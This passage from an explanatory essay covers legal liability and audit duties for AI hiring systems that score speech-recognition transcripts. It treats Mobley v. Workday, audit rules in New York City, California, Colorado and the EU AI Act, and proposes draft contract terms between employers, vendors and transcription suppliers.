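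The 2026 rulings have mostly concerned which claims can continue. A March 6 order addressed Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the complaint, and Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". The plaintiffs then amended their complaint. HR Dive (2026) reports that they defended their California claims partly by arguing that Workday develops and controls the tools from its California headquarters. At a June hearing, the judge called Workday's argument against applying California law "odd", according to Law360. Lawyers at Duane Morris describe a June decision on the motion to dismiss as significant but not a final ruling on the merits.

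The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the classes, which Workday says would include millions of people. The other asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The court has set a hearing on both for March 9, 2027.

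Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features, and that for most of the people in the age collective there is no evidence that the features ever scored them. It also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so applicants to the two groups of employers could report the same outcomes even if the groups had quite different selection rates.

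Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages. With good logs and voluntary demographic data, the two sides could resolve much of their current dispute.

### Could the agent theory reach a speech recognition supplier?

A general-purpose ASR service may use the same model to transcribe podcasts, medical notes and job interviews, and its supplier never sees a hiring decision. The argument for treating the supplier as an agent is that listening to answers is part of a human interviewer's job, so an employer that relies on software to do it has arguably delegated part of a traditional hiring function. Agency law also recognizes subagents, so the employer could delegate the interview to the vendor, and the vendor could delegate the listening to the supplier. The case is strongest when an unusable transcript ends an application, because nobody else then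 assesses the applicant.

The arguments against treating an automatic speech recognition (ASR) supplier as an employer's agent are stronger, at least when the supplier sells the same service to everyone. The court in Mobley v. Workday accepted the agent theory because Workday's customers had allegedly delegated the power to reject and advance candidates. An ASR supplier has no such power, because the vendor or employer writes the rule that rejects an applicant, even when a bad transcript triggers it. An agent also normally agrees to act on someone's behalf and under that person's control, and a supplier that sells on standard terms has agreed to neither. The supplier doesn't know what job is being filled, so it can't check whether a score is related to that job. If the theory covered such a supplier, it might also cover an internet provider whose poor connection garbled the audio.

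A supplier would face more legal risk if it marketed a product for job interviews, tuned it for the vendor, or supplied a quality rating knowing that the vendor would use it to screen out applicants. The complaint against Intuit, the employer, and HireVue, the vendor, names no transcription company, so it is unlikely to settle whether a supplier can be held liable.

### Rules that require or encourage audits

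| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Required testing | Would it catch a transcription error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 | Yearly independent audit of impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity | Only as part of an unexplained low ratio |
| California employment regulations | In force since October 1, 2025 | None, but testing counts as evidence | Only if someone chooses to look |
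| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | None | Possibly, one rejected applicant at a time |
| EU AI Act, rules for hiring systems | Start December 2, 2027 | Tests of accuracy and bias by the vendor | Probably, if the vendor tests the whole system |

#### New York City

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit must report impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, but may still face a discrimination claim.

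The city's rules exclude software that only transcribes an interview, so nobody has to audit an ASR service on its own. The rules do cover the scoring model, for which the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the invented example, that would be about 56% of the English group and 44% of the others, a ratio of 0.79. But the audit doesn't have to compare language groups, and the ratio wouldn't show that transcription had contributed to the gap. Using the median can also hide the effect of a strict cutoff. If the employer advanced only the top tenth of the English group and applied the same cutoff to the others, the ratio of the groups' selection rates would be 0.57, while the city's calculation would still give 0.79.

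Few employers seem to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these matter only if the city looks for violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported finding at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

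#### California

California's regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems, including software that analyzes word choice or voice in online interviews. They don't require an audit, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that found a large gap in transcription errors and ignored it could be worse off than one that acted on it, and an employer that never tested can't cite testing in its defense.

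The regulations also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which helps an auditor only if that data includes the transcripts. Their definition of an agent covers anyone who performs a traditional hiring function for an employer, including through an automated system. This definition resembles the theory in *Mobley* and leaves the same doubt about whether it covers ASR suppliers.

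#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The state had moved the law's start date from February 2026 to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* compares the two). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

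Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives rejected applicants the right to ask for correction of materially inaccurate personal data and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Either request could expose a transcription error. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. For an interview, that should mean listening to the recording. A transcript with "rooted" for "rerouted" looks like inaccurate personal data, but the law excludes predictions from the right to correction, and a vendor might argue that an automatic transcript is a prediction of what someone said. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 1, 2027, which may settle whether the right to correction covers transcripts.

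These rights help only people who know enough to ask. After rejecting an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain what part the system played and how the applicant can find out its name, version and developer. The applicant might still not realize that the system scored a transcript.

Unusually, the law's definition of a developer explicitly includes a company that makes a component marketed, configured or contracted for use in a covered system. It excludes a company whose component ends up in such a system without its "actual knowledge". A vendor can make this exclusion much harder for the supplier to claim by telling it in writing what the transcripts are for. The supplier's duties are then less clear, because the duties to describe known limitations and give notice of material updates apply to a covered system that the developer developed, and the supplier developed only part of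 one.

In state discrimination cases, the General Assembly requires courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers (the companies that use a system) according to their relative fault. This is very different from federal law after *Northwest Airlines*. An audit that separates transcription from scoring would be useful evidence, though a court would also have to consider what each company knew and did. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for another's part in the discrimination, but it still allows insurance.

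According to ArentFox Schiff, only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure and review duties, and violations carry penalties of up to $20,000 each. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act treats software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. The platform vendor would normally be the *provider*, which has most of the duties, and the employer would be the *deployer*. The rules for hiring systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the date to December 2, 2027.

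Under the amended text, the rules apply to a system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterward. A vendor could therefore have a reason to keep an inaccurate ASR service if replacing it would count as a significant change. The vendor could avoid this problem by replacing the service before that date.

Once the Act's rules apply, the provider has to test the system's accuracy and examine its data for bias. A scoring model trained on ASR transcripts inherits their errors, so a careful examination should cover those errors too. The Act doesn't prescribe a substitution test or a breakdown of error rates by accent, however, and the provider of a hiring system generally assesses its own compliance, with no outside auditor. A vendor that tests only the scoring model, using clean text, could miss the effect of transcription errors.

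Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) stresses that this duty covers suppliers of tools and services as well as AI models, but also that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. The July amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company.

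Suppliers of open-source components are exempt from the duty to make an agreement with the vendor, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A model that only transcribes speech is probably too narrow to be one, so a vendor that downloads a freely licensed speech model such as Whisper and runs it on its own servers can't demand an agreement from the developer. The vendor would then have to do all the testing itself. It can do this because it controls which version it runs and has the recordings.

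An ASR service might also count as high-risk itself. Although transcription resembles the narrow procedural tasks that the Act exempts, law firm Freshfields reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as exempting only separable components that do "not contribute to the high-risk purpose", and a transcript that a model scores clearly contributes to the score. Under the draft, high-risk uses would also count as intended if a supplier presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material promoted them. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

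European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which a bias test may need. The July amendments also add Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. An employer and a vendor would therefore have to divide the work, with the vendor returning scores under random codes and the employer comparing the groups.

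### A workable contract

None of these rules gives an employer everything it needs for an upstream audit, so the employer has to secure the rest by contract. The employer usually has no agreement with the ASR supplier, and the vendor can promise only what it controls or has obtained from the supplier. The same terms therefore need to appear in the employer's contract with the vendor and in the vendor's contract with the supplier. The draft below covers the substance of those terms, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

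| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Stated use | The supplier acknowledges that its transcripts feed hiring scores. |
| Error rates by group | Before launch and once a year, the vendor reports word error rates and unusable transcripts for each agreed group, with the number of speakers and a margin of error. It measures them on interview recordings against independent human transcripts. |
| Intermediate output | The vendor keeps each recording, transcript, confidence value, version number and score for four years, and delivers them within ten working days of a request. |
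| Version changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new ASR or scoring version, makes no change during a hiring round, and keeps the old version available for 90 days. Urgent security fixes need only prompt notice. |
| Audit rights | Once a year, and after any version change or credible complaint, the employer's auditor may have transcripts rescored under random codes. The auditor doesn't get source code or model weights. |
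| Duty to correct | If transcription errors cause a statistically significant net loss of passes in any agreed group, the vendor proposes a repair within 30 days and completes it within 90. Until then, people correct the transcripts before scoring. |

The first term may be the hardest to get, even though it costs nothing. A supplier that doesn't want these duties could forbid the use of its service in hiring. That would be inconvenient, but the vendor is better off finding out before signing than during a lawsuit.

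The ban on changes during a hiring round fills a gap, since HireVue's published freeze mentions only the scoring model. Keeping the old version for 90 days lets an auditor run the same recordings through both versions. A supplier that offers only its latest model can't agree to this, so its vendor should at least keep every transcript and its creation date.

The draft uses the substitution test to trigger the duty to correct, rather than a simpler fixed limit on the gap in error rates, because a gap can occur by chance and may not affect any scores. In the invented example, the 35 losses and 16 gains would trigger the duty. Small groups will rarely produce a significant result, so the contract should also give anyone with an unusable transcript a human review or another way to answer, regardless of the statistics. Every repair should apply to all applicants.

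The contract should give the employer a remedy it can use quickly, such as the right to suspend automated scoring without paying for it and to leave the contract if the vendor misses the 90-day deadline. Colorado would void much of a broad promise by the vendor to cover the employer's legal costs, and such a promise does nothing for the applicants. The contract should also let the employer show audit results to regulators. Otherwise, a confidentiality clause could prevent the employer from proving that it had tested the system.

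An employer with 50 vacancies a year won't get all of these terms from a large vendor. If it can get only two, it should ask for intermediate output and notice of version changes, since these let it run its own tests later. Article 25 of the EU AI Act also allows the AI Office to publish free model terms for contracts between vendors and their suppliers, which could help smaller vendors that lack bargaining power.

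### Do audit duties favor large vendors?

Much of an audit's cost does not depend on how many customers a vendor has. Suppose a full yearly test costs $50,000 (an invented figure). A vendor with 1,000 customers spends $50 per customer, while a vendor with ten spends $5,000 per customer. The large vendor can also demand better terms from suppliers, and it has enough recordings to measure error rates for less common languages. Strict rules could push small vendors out, leaving more employers dependent on the same few systems and more applicants exposed to the same errors everywhere they apply.

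New York provides little evidence either way, because so few employers have visibly complied. To reduce the burden, the EU's amended Act lets smaller companies file simplified technical documents and caps their fines at lower amounts. Colorado dropped its impact assessment requirement, which removes a cost for vendors of every size but also removes a chance to find errors.

Having vendors share the expensive part of testing seems better than exempting small vendors, since a bad transcript hurts an applicant just as much when a small vendor scores it. If $30,000 of the hypothetical $50,000 cost goes on paid volunteers' recordings and reference transcripts, ten vendors that shared them would pay $23,000 each. They would still have to keep the recordings away from the ASR suppliers. Regulators could also base the amount of testing on how many applicants a system scores, because a small vendor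 with one very large customer can affect more people than a bigger vendor whose customers rarely hire.
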